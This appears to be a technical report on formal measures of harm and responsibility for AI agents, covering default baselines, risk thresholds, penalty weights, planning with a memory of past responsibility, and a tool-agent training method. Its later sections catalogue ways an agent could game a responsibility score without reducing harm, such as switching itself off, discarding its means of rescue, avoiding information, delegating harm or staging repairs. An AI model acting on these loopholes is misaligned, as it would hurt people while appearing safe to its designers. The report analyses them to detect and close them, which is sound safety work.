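Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose using a default utility instead of a default action. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than both the default utility and some alternative outcome. The default depends on what the person could reasonably expect. For example, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects tips.

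One objection to Richens and colleagues' account of harm is that it can never count a default action as harmful. For example, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and that someone asking whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no drug. This answers the objection about what "harm" means, but it also confirms that an agent's choices depend heavily on the baseline. A doctor robot with the guidelines as its default has no harm-based reason to depart from them for an unusual patient.

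Another objection concerns harms that would have happened anyway. Suppose a military drone mistakes a refugee camp for a rebel camp and bombs it, killing refugees whom the rebels were about to kill. Compared with doing nothing, the bombing made nobody worse off. For such cases, Richens and colleagues have a second version of their measure that leaves out some causal paths from the action to the result. Here it would leave out the path by which the bombing prevented the rebel attack, and so count the deaths as harm. Beckers and colleagues complain that this lets the modeller pick whichever paths give the desired answer.

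The reply uses two stories with the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals 1 dollar from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing 2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. Many people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice did not, so a formula based only on causal structure must get one of the stories wrong. This is a good reason to leave the paths open when judging a case, but an agent's designer must fix them in advance.

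In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern recalculate the harm of the two treatments by comparing each with every alternative, not only with no treatment. Treatment 2 then harms all of the 20% of patients who die from it. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients to die, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients. Richens and colleagues answer that doctors would call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful, since it leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would.

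Beckers and colleagues also point out that with no treatment as the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. If treatment 2 were the only one available, minimising harm would mean leaving patients untreated. Under the weighted rule, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the hospital withholds the treatment only if λ is above 3.

Defining harm relative to the default utility can miss harm that is later offset. Richens et al. describe a thief who takes money from Bob's account, after which a colleague gives Bob the same amount. Bob ends up with what he expected to have, so under this definition the theft did not harm him. A robot that pushes a child into the water and then returns the child to normal could also escape the penalty, unless the designer defines the outcome to include the time in the water.

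The quantitative definition can also leave an agent indifferent between a better and a worse outcome. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that can swerve into a fence, mildly injuring its driver Bob (utility 0.5), or hit a stationary car, severely injuring him (utility 0). Being unhurt has a utility of 1, which is also the default. Their definition of causation lets us hold some facts fixed, including that the car did not hit the other vehicle. With that fixed, Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not swerved, so swerving counts as causing a harm of 0.5. Not swerving causes a severe injury instead of a mild one, which is also a harm of 0.5, so a car that minimised this harm would have no preference. An agent should instead use their stricter version, which excludes harms that prevented something worse and gives 0 for swerving and 0.5 for not swerving.

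Neither approach is better in every case. For planning, a fixed default action is easier to compute, and it doesn't require the designer to decide what everyone is entitled to. But it works only where there is an obvious baseline, such as leaving people alone.

### Absolute prohibitions and small risks

No finite weight rules out a harm regardless of the benefit. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could kidnap Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. If every life counts as 1 and leaving Billy alone is the default, taking his organs has a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1, a net gain of 4, so any λ above 4 prevents it. With n patients, λ would have to be above n − 1. A designer who thinks the hospital must not do this for any number of patients needs to cap the harm allowed or give avoiding harm absolute priority.

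Such prohibitions are clear when the agent knows what will happen, but much less clear when it doesn't. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) consider a skier who is endangering several people, when nobody is sure whether he intends to. They ask whether one may kill him to save the others, if killing him is absolutely wrong unless he intends the harm. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. If p is the probability that an act breaks the prohibition, such a theory can forbid the act whenever p is above 0, only when p is 1, or when p is above some limit in between.

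A rule against every act with p above 0 would forbid almost everything. A person who must never risk breaking a promise could hardly act, since any act might break one they have forgotten. Giving R absolute priority has a similar effect on the robot. Even waiting on the jetty carries some risk, because the child might trip over the robot. If waiting had an R of 0.0001 and going home had an R of 0.00009, the robot would go home, whatever the patient needed. Utility would matter only when acts had exactly the same R, which is rare when probabilities are estimated.

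Forbidding only what is certain has the opposite fault, because almost nothing is certain and the prohibition would never apply. That leaves a limit. But suppose the robot has two errands on the jetty, each with an independent 0.03 risk of knocking a child in. Each passes a limit of 0.05. The probability that at least one child falls is

1 − 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.0591

which is over the limit. So the robot may do the first errand whether or not it does the second, and the second whether or not it does the first, but it may not do both. Huemer thinks this violates a basic principle, that two right acts do not make a wrong one.

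### Applying the limit to acts, plans or victims

Defenders of limits have to choose what the limit applies to, and each choice gives a different result for the two errands.

| The 0.05 limit applies to | Two errands, different children | Two errands, same child |
|---|---|---|
| Each act | Passes | Passes |
| The whole plan | Fails | Fails |
| The risk to each child | Passes | Fails |

Judging each act separately removes the conflict by ignoring the total risk. The robot may do both errands, or even a hundred, although the probability that a child falls on at least one of a hundred is 0.95. The result also depends on how the designer divides the robot's day into acts. If the two errands count as one trip, its risk is 0.0591 and the robot may not make it.

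Judging the whole plan blocks the second errand unless the robot can cut its risk to about 0.02. This is the natural reading of a limit on total responsibility, but Huemer shows how restrictive it becomes for many acts. He imagines courts that convict only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit, which is 0.00005 if the limit is 0.05. At a risk of 0.00005 each, the 1,026th conviction would take the total over the limit, and a large country convicts far more people than that.

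It is also unclear whose acts belong to the plan. If each agent has its own limit, a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence needs stronger evidence in the next trial than a new juror does. An owner could likewise send two robots to get both errands done, without making the children any safer. If all agents share one limit, a robot may have to stop work because of what a stranger's robot did yesterday. Whether the robot's own past errands should still count is a question about planning over time.

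Limiting the risk to each child is more promising for the errands, since two different children each face a risk of only 0.03. But Huemer gives a counterexample in which the limit is 10%. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, and killing a million civilians. No civilian in those cities faces a risk above 10%, so the limit permits destroying a city but forbids shooting the man.

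Some absolutists would instead forbid only intended harm, reasoning that an agent at least knows its own intentions. This rule would permit both errands, since the robot doesn't mean to knock anyone in. Huemer replies that the problem returns whenever an agent means to harm someone who might be innocent, because absolutists must still specify how likely innocence has to be for the harm to be forbidden.

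His own solution is to give up absolute priority. If breaking the rule for certain has a finite weight W, breaking it with probability p has weight p × W. With λ = 10, each errand is then worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and two are worth 0.4 if the scores add up, or 0.409 with the modified product. Adding the second errand therefore doesn't suddenly reverse the robot's reasons.

A robot's designer should rely mainly on a weight on responsibility. A cap is still useful in case the weight turns out to be too low, but it should cover whole plans over a stated period and all the robots under one owner. The designer has to accept that such a cap will sometimes block an errand that would have been fine on its own.

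### Charging for the risk or for the harm

A contribution is usually already a probability, so an agent must not multiply it by the probability of harm. Averaging Beckers's degree of responsibility for the robot that takes down a fence counts the chance of harm twice, as does subtracting a contribution only when the harm occurs. For running past the child, this double counting cuts the average penalty from 0.1 to 0.01. The table shows how this changes what the robot does when λ is 10.

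| What the designer subtracts (times λ) | Average for walking | Average for running | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contribution, at the act | 0.03 | 0.1 | Walks |
| The contribution, only if the child falls | 0.0009 | 0.01 | Runs |
| 1, only if the child falls | 0.03 | 0.1 | Walks |

Raising λ can't repair the double counting in general, because the increase needed to restore the right penalty depends on the risk. λ would have to be ten times as large for a risk of 0.1 and 33 times as large for a risk of 0.03.

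Harm-penalised utility also multiplies two probabilities, but they measure different things. A patient who receives treatment 2 has a 0.2 chance of dying. If the patient dies, the harm is 0.5, the probability that they would have lived without the treatment. Multiplying the two gives the correct expected harm, 0.1.

Subtracting 1 whenever a child falls is an ordinary penalty for the harm, and it ranks the three options the same way as penalising the agent's contribution. The rankings match in any single decision where the agent knows all the probabilities, because each option's contribution is then its probability of harm minus the same constant. A responsibility score therefore adds nothing here to a utility function that already penalises the harm. It makes a difference when the designer has no probabilities for some events, or when other agents share in the outcome.

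Choosing whether to penalize an agent for the act or for the harm also means choosing whether to allow moral luck, the philosophers' term for judging people differently because of things they could not control. Suppose two robots run along identical jetties and only one hits a child. Penalizing the act gives both robots the same score, while penalizing the harm gives a 1 to the robot that hit the child and a 0 to the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness would also be the same for both robots, because it depends on the probabilities an agent had beforehand.

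An agent has to choose before it knows how luck will affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. The curative drug would have the best result, but she can't choose on that basis because she doesn't know which drug it is. If B and C are equally likely to be fatal, each contributes 0.5 to the probability of his death and A contributes 0, so a penalty for responsibility that is assessed when she acts steers her to A.

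Penalizing an agent when harm occurs, rather than when it acts, has the practical advantage of not relying on the agent's own estimates. Suppose a robot believes that running carries a 0.01 risk of falling when the true risk is 0.1. A penalty based on its estimate is only 0.01 per run, whereas a penalty of 1 for each fall averages 0.1 per run. A designer can therefore let the robot plan with contributions and use its record of actual falls to check whether its probabilities are right. Subtracting both penalties from its utility would double the weight given to falls.

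### Setting the weight

The weight λ has units, so if the designer multiplies every utility by 10, λ has to rise by the same factor to leave the robot's choices unchanged. The role of λ also depends on whether U already includes the victim's loss. Harm-penalised utility includes it, so λ adds a further penalty for having caused the loss, whereas in the jetty example U leaves it out and λ has to account for all of it.

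The most direct way to set λ is to ask the designer what benefit would just justify a given risk. If the designer thinks a benefit of 0.5 just justifies a 0.03 risk to the child, λ is 0.5/0.03 = 16.7. This assumes that benefits to one person can make up for risks to another, and that a risk ten times as large needs ten times the benefit. Asking about several risks is an easy way to check the second assumption. If the designer requires a benefit of 0.5 for a risk of 0.03 but 5 for a risk of 0.1, the two answers give different values of λ, 16.7 and 50.

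A designer can also choose λ by working backwards from a rule that people already accept. In the original jetty example, a cap of 0.05 makes the robot walk, and so does any λ between 4.3 and 16.7. This method only narrows λ to a range, and it assumes that whoever set the cap had ordinary stakes in mind. For the critically ill patient, the range would be 429 to 1,667.

In medicine, the weight can come from a required ratio of benefit to harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a debate over the rule

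treat if P(benefit) > (1 + λ) × P(harm)

where benefit means that the patient lives but would have died untreated, and harm means the reverse. Setting λ = 0 gives the standard practice of treating whenever treatment raises the average recovery rate. Richens and colleagues consider a fairly large λ appropriate for drugs because regulators expect benefits to be much greater than harms. A ratio of this kind assumes that no treatment is the right baseline. It also needs P(benefit) and P(harm) separately, and a trial gives only the difference between them unless one adds assumptions about what would have happened to each patient.

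Even a large weight on harm may not make the agent take a precaution that seems natural. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who is used to a medication that keeps him stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure him completely (utility 1) but might kill him (utility 0). If the default utility is 0.5, continuing the medication does no harm, and surgery with a probability p of death has an expected harm of 0.5p. Minimising harm alone therefore favours the medication, however small p is. If the agent instead subtracts harm from utility with a weight λ, and the risk of death is 1%, surgery scores 0.99 − 0.005λ and the medication scores 0.5, so the agent stays with the medication only if λ is above 98.

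Fitting the weight to people's actual choices assumes that those choices are worth copying. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a car company deciding how fast its driverless cars should go. Driving at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. If death has a utility of −1,000,000, a safe fast trip 1 and a safe slow trip 0.9, the slow trip has the higher expected utility, by about 0.4. Most buyers still prefer the fast one, apparently because they treat the risk as 0. But people take a one-in-a-million risk from poison gas very seriously, so a weight fitted to how they drive would be far too low for a chemical plant.

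Finally, a designer can raise λ in simulation until the agent behaves as intended. At the snowy junction, where two cars approach on a collision course, the second car brakes only if its λ is above 24. The designer needs no theory of what a harm is worth, but the simulated benefits must match the real ones. If the second car's passenger is in twice as much of a hurry, a λ just above 24 is no longer enough.

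## Planning when past responsibility counts

Ordinary planning works backwards from the end and gives each state a single value, the most utility the agent can still expect from there. This fails when utility depends on history. Suppose the designer gives the lake robot no credit for rescuing a child it pushed. A rescue is then worth 0.5 if the child slipped and 0 if the robot pushed the child, so no single value for "child in the water" is right in both cases. Adding a summary of the past to the state fixes this. What the agent has to remember depends on the aggregation rule, and under one common arrangement it needs no memory. Calculations below without a citation are new.

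### Adding a summary of the past to the state

Researchers call a reward Markovian if it depends only on the present state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether another pill is good or bad depends on when the patient took the last one. The paper's method adds just enough history to each state to make the reward Markovian. For instance, rewarding only the first time the agent reaches a goal requires one extra bit in each state to record whether the agent has reached it before. In the paper's smallest example, a process with two states becomes one with four.

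Every plan for the expanded process corresponds to a history-dependent plan for the original one with the same value, so solving the expanded process with standard methods also solves the original problem. However, the extra states slow most planning methods down. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) builds the expanded process automatically by pairing each original state with the current states of several automata, which are simple machines that track the rewarded behaviours.

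The decision trees that Hiller and colleagues use avoid the problem, since only one path leads to each node, but they need a separate node for every history. A summary merges histories whose differences don't affect the score. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) describe such a summary by its possible values, its starting value, and a rule that updates it after each action. They study fairness between people, but the same construction works for responsibility.

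| Rule | What the agent stores | Update after a contribution r |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Total T, starting at 0 | T + r |
| Average | Total T and count n, both starting at 0 | T + r and n + 1 |
| Maximum | Largest contribution M, starting at 0 | The larger of M and r |
| Modified product | Product q of the (1 − r) terms, starting at 1 | q × (1 − r) |

Discounted blame, the sequence score from Yun and colleagues that gives repeated harms less weight, uses situations instead of contributions. The agent stores how often it has visited each harmful situation. If the starting situation is fixed, these counts are enough to calculate the score, because they determine the weight of each visit and the number of harms to divide by. The lake robot needs two counts, one for a child in the water and one for going home without a rescue.

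Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the score takes finitely many values and a finite automaton can compute the score of any history. If there are only finitely many possible contributions, the maximum always meets this condition. The other rules in the table can fail to meet it over an endless future, because a total can grow forever and a product can keep shrinking. Alamdari and colleagues point out, however, that an agent may not run long enough to exhaust its memory.

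With a larger state space, an agent learning by trial and error also needs more experience. Alamdari and colleagues reduce the amount needed by using the rule that updates the agent's memory, which the agent already has. After each real experience, the agent can compute what would have happened with a different past and train on that too. A robot that learns about pushing with a clean record also learns how much utility it would have lost from the same push with a bad record. In a simulated doughnut shop with five customers, their agent shared doughnuts more fairly than the other agents with memory that they tested.

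### The planning recursion for the modified product

Suppose the agent's utility is its total ordinary utility minus λ times its final responsibility score. Let u(s, a) be the ordinary utility of action a in state s, and r(s, a) its contribution. Let V_k(s, q) be the most the agent can expect from here with k decisions left, counting the penalty for its whole record. When no decisions remain, it pays the penalty:

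V₀(s, q) = −λ(1 − q)

Before that, it chooses the action with the highest value of

u(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{k−1}(s′, q × (1 − r(s, a)))

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V_k(s, q) is that highest value. The only change from ordinary planning is that q travels with the state.

In the example of the machine operator who can ignore three warnings, suppose λ is 1 and each hour of continued use brings a benefit of 0.5, even if the machine then breaks. As before, continuing contributes 0.9, 0.9 and 1 at the three warnings. The calculation starts from the last warning and works back.

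| Warning | q on arrival | Value of repairing | Value of continuing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | Continue |
| Second | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.441 | Continue |
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.441 = −0.354 | Repair |

An operator with a clean record repairs the machine at the first warning. But if it ignores that warning by mistake, it also ignores the others, including the last, when a breakdown is certain. An operator that forgot its record before the third warning would repair the machine, because it would compare 0 with −0.5.

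### When the past drops out

The recursion simplifies if the agent has no other goals. Let F be the product of the (1 − r) terms still to come. The final score is 1 − qF, and q is already fixed, so the agent minimises its expected score by maximising the expected value of F. The best plan is therefore the same for every q above 0, so the agent can ignore its past. If q is 0, because some earlier decision contributed 1, the score is 1 whatever the agent does next, so every plan is equally good.

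Other goals bring the past back. The agent's utility is now

U − λ(1 − qF) = U − λq(1 − F) − λ(1 − q)

The last term is fixed, and 1 − F is the score an agent with a clean record would get for the same future decisions. An agent with record q therefore behaves exactly like an agent with a clean record and a responsibility weight of λq. For example, after a contribution of 0.9, q is 0.1, so an agent with a weight of 10 behaves like a clean-record agent with a weight of 1.

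This can make even a careful robot reckless. In the example of the robot carrying medicine past a child, a robot with λ = 10 walks, but it would run if the weight were below 4.3. Each walk contributes a responsibility of 0.03. If one score covers every errand and the robot plans one errand at a time, its effective weight falls to 4.26 after 28 walks, and it runs on the 29th errand. A robot that plans all its errands together anticipates that the penalty for further wrongdoing will fall, so it runs on every errand if it has 15 or more.

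With the sum, past responsibility doesn't affect the agent's choices, whether or not it has other goals. Its utility is U − λT minus λ times the contributions still to come, and nothing it does now can change λT. The designer can subtract λr at each decision, and this penalty is an ordinary Markovian reward as long as the state and action determine r. The agent needs to track its running total only if the designer also sets a cap. Ease of planning is therefore another reason to prefer the sum.

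The maximum and the average are less convenient. Under the maximum, even an agent that cares only about responsibility makes choices that depend on its past, because it is indifferent among all contributions no larger than its largest so far. Under the average, such an agent can ignore its past only if it cannot change how many decisions it will make. If the agent also has other goals, each new contribution counts for less as its record grows.

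### Counting everything, resetting and fading

A designer might also decide that old contributions should stop counting. The agent could start each task with a clean record, or its old score could fade with time. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, compare full memory, no memory and fading memory for an agent that shares out resources. Their fading total is

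new total = f × old total + latest amount

where f is a number below 1. With f = 0.9, an amount loses half its weight in 6.6 steps, and with f = 0.99 it takes 69. A full total can grow without limit. An average stays within its range, but updating it requires a count that grows without limit. The fading total can never exceed the largest single amount divided by 1 − f, so the state space stays the same size however long the agent runs.

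They tested this by training an agent to share two items per step among ten recipients, two of whom always had high need. With full memory, the agent learned to share fairly over periods of up to 500 steps, but over 10,000 steps it did no better than an agent with no memory. Agents with fading memory continued to learn, and f = 0.99 worked well for both fairness measures they tried.

This is weaker support for fading responsibility than it seems, because a weighted sum of contributions needs no stored total, and q in the modified product stays between 0 and 1. Kumar and Yeoh also appeal to research showing that people become more forgiving over time, but that research describes how people judge others and doesn't settle what a robot should be allowed to forget.

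The table compares the three kinds of memory for the medicine robot. The cap applies to the sum of the robot's contributions, and the fading total loses 10% an hour.

| Memory | Weight with the modified product | Cap of 0.05 on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | Past wrongs make new ones cheaper for good | One walk, then never another |
| Resets for each task | Wrongs are cheaper only within the same task | One walk per task |
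| Fades | Past wrongs make new ones cheaper for a while | A second walk after four hours, then one every nine |

A robot can exploit each kind of memory. If all past responsibility counts, a robot with a bad record has little reason to behave well under the modified product. If the record resets for each task, the robot has a reason to commit its wrongs within one task, and under a cap it has a reason to split one task into several. If past responsibility fades, the modified product gives the robot a reason to commit a second wrong soon after the first, while a capped robot only has to wait for its record to fade. Fading also violates Hiller and colleagues' anonymity axiom, because the score then depends on when a decision was made.

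A reset can also make the robot overlook delayed harm. Suppose the robot takes down a fence during one task and a child falls in during the next. The robot must still know that the fence is down after its score is cleared, or it has no reason to put the fence back.

The timing of the penalty also matters. Alamdari and colleagues describe two plans for sending vaccines to two countries over four months. Both deliver 40,000 doses to each country, but one plan supplies country A first. An assessment at the end shows no difference, while monthly assessments show that A was ahead for part of the time under that plan. Repeated assessment of responsibility can create a bad incentive. If the designer subtracts the running total every evening from Monday to Friday, a contribution made on Monday counts five times and one made on Friday counts once, so the robot has a reason to leave its harm until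 Friday. Subtracting a faded total at the end of the day has the opposite effect. A contribution of 0.9 made ten hours earlier counts as only 0.31, so the robot has a reason to do its harm early.

The simplest way to avoid both incentives is to subtract each contribution once, in full, when the robot makes the decision. Fading is more useful in a cap on responsibility, because the cap then limits how often the robot may take a risk but doesn't eventually stop it from working.

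### Harming once now to avoid five harms later

An agent that looks ahead may find that doing harm now would reduce the total harm it is responsible for. Suppose a faulty update tonight will make a robot push five children into a lake tomorrow. The robot can escape the update only by leaving now along a crowded jetty, where it is certain to knock one child into the water.

The robot faces a dilemma only because it cannot rely on itself to refuse to push anyone tomorrow. If it could, staying would contribute 0, because the tree measures of contribution assume that an agent will make the best of its later choices. Because it can't, the designer has to treat tomorrow's pushes as events that the robot can foresee but will not be able to control.

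| Rule | Leave now, harming one | Stay, harming five tomorrow | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over victims | 1 | 5 | Leaves |
| One score for "someone is harmed", using the maximum or the modified product | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Ban on any act certain to harm someone | Not allowed | Allowed today | Stays |

Under the single score, each push contributes 1, and five pushes still combine to 1. If each push contributed 0.5 instead, the modified product would be 0.5 for one push and 0.97 for five, so the robot would be indifferent between one push and five only if each push contributed the maximum of 1.

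Making a duty relative to the agent doesn't settle this case, because the robot itself does the harm either way. The philosopher Christa Johnson calls this puzzle the intrapersonal paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results.

One response is to make the duty relative to a time as well, so that at each moment the agent must avoid doing harm at that moment. This implies that the robot should stay, but it is hard to justify in terms of responsibility. The robot will be just as responsible for tomorrow's pushes as for today's, and someone who cares about not doing harm themselves seems to have a reason to care about tomorrow's pushes too.

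Frances Kamm instead bases the duty on the victim's status. In *Morality, Mortality* (1996), she considers someone who has set a bomb that will kill five people and can now stop it only by killing a bystander. He would then have killed one person rather than five, yet Kamm thinks he may not do it. She holds that the bystander's status rules out using him in this way, whoever the killer is and whatever else the killer has done. Critics ask why such an important status should not be protected as often as possible, which would mean killing the one. Kamm answers that the status consists in what others are permitted to do to a person, and does not depend on how many people are killed.

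A designer who accepts the time-relativity explanation might give extra weight to the present act. If a contribution made now counts 1 + m times as much as a later one, the robot stays when m is above 4, and with n later victims m has to be above n − 1. But then the robot's ranking of plans changes as time passes. It can't assume that it will carry out the plan it makes now, so it has to predict its later choices as it would another agent's. A designer who accepts Kamm's view might instead ban certain acts, removing them before the robot compares any scores.

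A ban on pushing children is not enough by itself, because it would give the robot no reason to press a button that could stop the update. It is better to rule out the banned acts and then have the robot choose the remaining act with the lowest sum. The robot would then press the button but would not leave along the jetty. Where harm is uncertain, the ban still needs a limit on risk, with the difficulties that such limits bring.

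### Labelling errors and repairs during training

*Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) applies some of these ideas to training language models that use software tools, for example to search a catalogue and place an order. Its method, ECHO, adds penalties and credits for individual steps to the usual reward for completing the task. The main example is a user who asks for item A and wants to pay only by gift card.

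| What the agent does | Label | Effect on that step |
|---|---|---|
| Selects item B | New error | Penalty |
| Checks the stock of B before the mistake is visible | Inherited consequence | None |
| Keeps using B after the mistake is visible | Missed correction | Penalty |
| Switches to item A | Successful correction | Limited credit |
| Pays by credit card | New error | Penalty |

A separate language model, which doesn't change during training, acts as judge. It reads the whole record to find possible errors and check whether repairs worked. It then reassesses up to eight steps, seeing only what the agent could see at the time. This keeps hindsight out of the judgement, so an agent isn't penalised for relying on wrong information if it had no warning. When several steps lead to the same consequence, they share the penalty equally. For example, selecting B and failing to correct it each receive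 half of the penalty for the wrong item. Diao and colleagues present equal shares as a convention, because one cannot tell from a single record how much each step contributed.

Credit for repairing an error depends on what caused it. If the agent caused it, all the repairs of that error together earn at most half of the original penalty. If a verified outside event caused it, the repair earns full credit, and if the cause is unknown, it earns none. An agent that makes an error with penalty D and repairs it therefore ends with −0.5D at best. Breaking the same thing again counts as a new error with a new penalty, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the cycle. This rule gives up non-recovery but keeps a positive reason to repair things, as does taking 0.2 from the lake robot for a push and returning 0.1 for the rescue.

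The label for missed corrections supplies a second reason, because even an agent that can earn no credit for a repair gets another penalty if it leaves a visible error that it could fix. A designer who insists on non-recovery could keep this label and drop the credit. Full credit for outside accidents has the same drawback as in the example of the loose plank on the jetty, since an agent that can influence its surroundings may do better where accidents are common. ECHO also caps the total step penalties for each attempt at a task. Once an agent reaches the cap, further errors add nothing to the total, although the agent may still lose the reward for completing the task.

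Diao and colleagues trained two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 92 customer service tasks. At both sizes, ECHO had the best score on five of six tests of tool use. Some margins over rival methods were small. On one customer service test, the larger model scored 40.56% and the best rival scored 40.16%. Comparisons with simpler rewards for the same model are more informative about the labels. On that test, ECHO scored 9.51 percentage points higher than training with only the final reward, and 2.77 points higher than training that also penalised the first error in each attempt.

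Removing any part of the method lowered the scores. Removing the judge's second assessment, which is made without hindsight, lowered them most, and removing the limits on repair credit lowered them least. The limits may have had little effect because ECHO applies each credit only to the step that earned it, so none of the reward for a repair goes to the original error. An agent that plans ahead to maximise its total lacks this protection, so the limits matter more for it. The tests also measure completed tasks, so they are poor evidence about whether an agent would cause errors in order to fix them.

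The limit also doesn't guarantee that training makes errors rarer. Diao and colleagues give a counterexample in which one adjustable number controls both how often a model makes an error and how often it repairs one. If repair credit is half the penalty and the repair rate responds more than four times as strongly to that number as the error rate does, the first training update increases both rates. A reward under which staged repairs always bring a net loss can therefore still train a model to make more errors.

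## Testing whether the agent lowers its score without preventing harm

An agent may find a way to lower its responsibility score without reducing harm, so a falling score doesn't prove that fewer people are getting hurt. To check, a designer can compare two courses of action that end in the same harm. The agent must have had the same chance to prevent the harm in both, as far as it could tell. Otherwise the scores may rightly differ, as they do between a child the robot pushed and a child who slipped. If one course still scores lower, an agent that minimises its score has a reason to choose it. Calculations without a citation are original to this report.

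| Loophole | First course | Second course | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Robot leaves a fallen child in the water and goes home | Robot leaves the child and switches itself off | It ends its task when something goes wrong |
| Loss of control | Robot keeps its rescue pole but doesn't use it | Robot throws the pole away before a child falls in | It gives up its means of preventing harm |
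| Deliberate ignorance | Robot looks where a child is sitting, then hits the child | Robot doesn't look, and hits the child | It avoids free information |
| Delegation | Robot pushes a child in | Robot orders a second robot to do it | It hands over the harmful steps |
| Sharing | Factory kills the fish on its own | Factory dumps the same waste while another dumps enough to kill them anyway | It joins in harms it would refuse to do alone |
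| Offsetting | Robot puts a safe vase where it will break | Robot saves a vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back | It undoes its own good results |

The next table gives the total contribution for each course, first and then second. It includes a fourth measure, which Heitzig and Hiller base on the worst case. Let

m(v) = the minimum over strategies s of the maximum over scenarios z of ℓ(v, s, z)

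The quantity m(v) is the lowest upper limit on the likelihood of harm that the agent can guarantee. An action a contributes m(v[a]) − m(v), where m(v[a]) is the worst value over all the nodes the agent can't tell apart.

| Loophole | Guaranteed likelihood | Worst-case likelihood | Risk taking | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Loss of control | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
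| Deliberate ignorance | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Delegation | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Sharing | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Offsetting | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Risk taking is the only measure that gives equal scores in every row, which is a reason to prefer it. However, it does not account for how likely each scenario is, so it is too cautious in several of the cases below.

The designer can also test the pairs on the finished agent by adding a harmless option worth 0 and attaching the same benefit to both harmful courses. With a responsibility weight of 10, the agent should refuse both harmful courses until the benefit exceeds 10. If it accepts the second course for a benefit of 0.01, it can still lower its score without preventing harm.

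### Inaction

Suppose a child has fallen in by accident just before the robot's history begins. Under Yun and colleagues' blame score, a rescue scores 0 and going home scores −0.15. But the robot also scores 0 if it switches itself off and the history stops at the opening situation, so it has no reason to prefer a rescue. If it loses 0.01 for wear on its motors during a rescue, it switches itself off. The sum of harms has the same problem, since it also gives 0 for both a rescue and switching off.

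The remedy is to score a fixed period, whether or not the robot is running. If the score covers the next two moments, a robot that switches itself off gets −0.4 on the sum of harms, because the child is in the water for both moments. A robot that rescues the child at once still gets 0.

Contribution measures have a different gap, which comes from how the harm is defined. A designer might prevent staged rescues by counting every ending in which the child was ever in the water as harmful. Once a child has fallen in, every ending counts as harmful, so leaving the child there adds nothing to the agent's measured contribution. The designer therefore needs to treat falling in and being left in the water as separate outcomes.

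| What happens | "Child has been in the water" | "Child is left in the water" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child falls, robot rescues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Child falls, robot leaves | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot pushes, then rescues | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot pushes, then leaves | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The sum treats a soaking and an abandonment as equally bad, so the designer should also give the second outcome more weight.

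Richens and colleagues' harm measure has a similar gap when the default action is to do nothing. Their harm-penalised utility still gives the robot a reason to help, because it includes the child's utility. But if a designer adds only the harm term to some other goal, the robot loses that reason.

Penalizing inaction can also go too far. A robot penalized one point for every child it leaves in the water will pull out children who are swimming safely, so the tests should include such a child.

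### Loss of control

An agent can avoid responsibility for failing to act by making sure beforehand that it can't act. In the test, a robot has a rescue pole, and nobody knows how likely a child is to fall in.

While the robot has the pole, the lowest likelihood of a drowning that it can achieve is 0 in every scenario. Once it has thrown the pole away, that likelihood is 0 if no child falls in and 1 if a child does. Under risk taking, throwing the pole away therefore contributes 1. If a child then falls in, the robot has nothing left to decide and adds nothing more, so its total is 1, the same as for a robot that keeps its pole and stands by. Under guaranteed likelihood, throwing the pole away contributes 0, because in the best case no child falls in.

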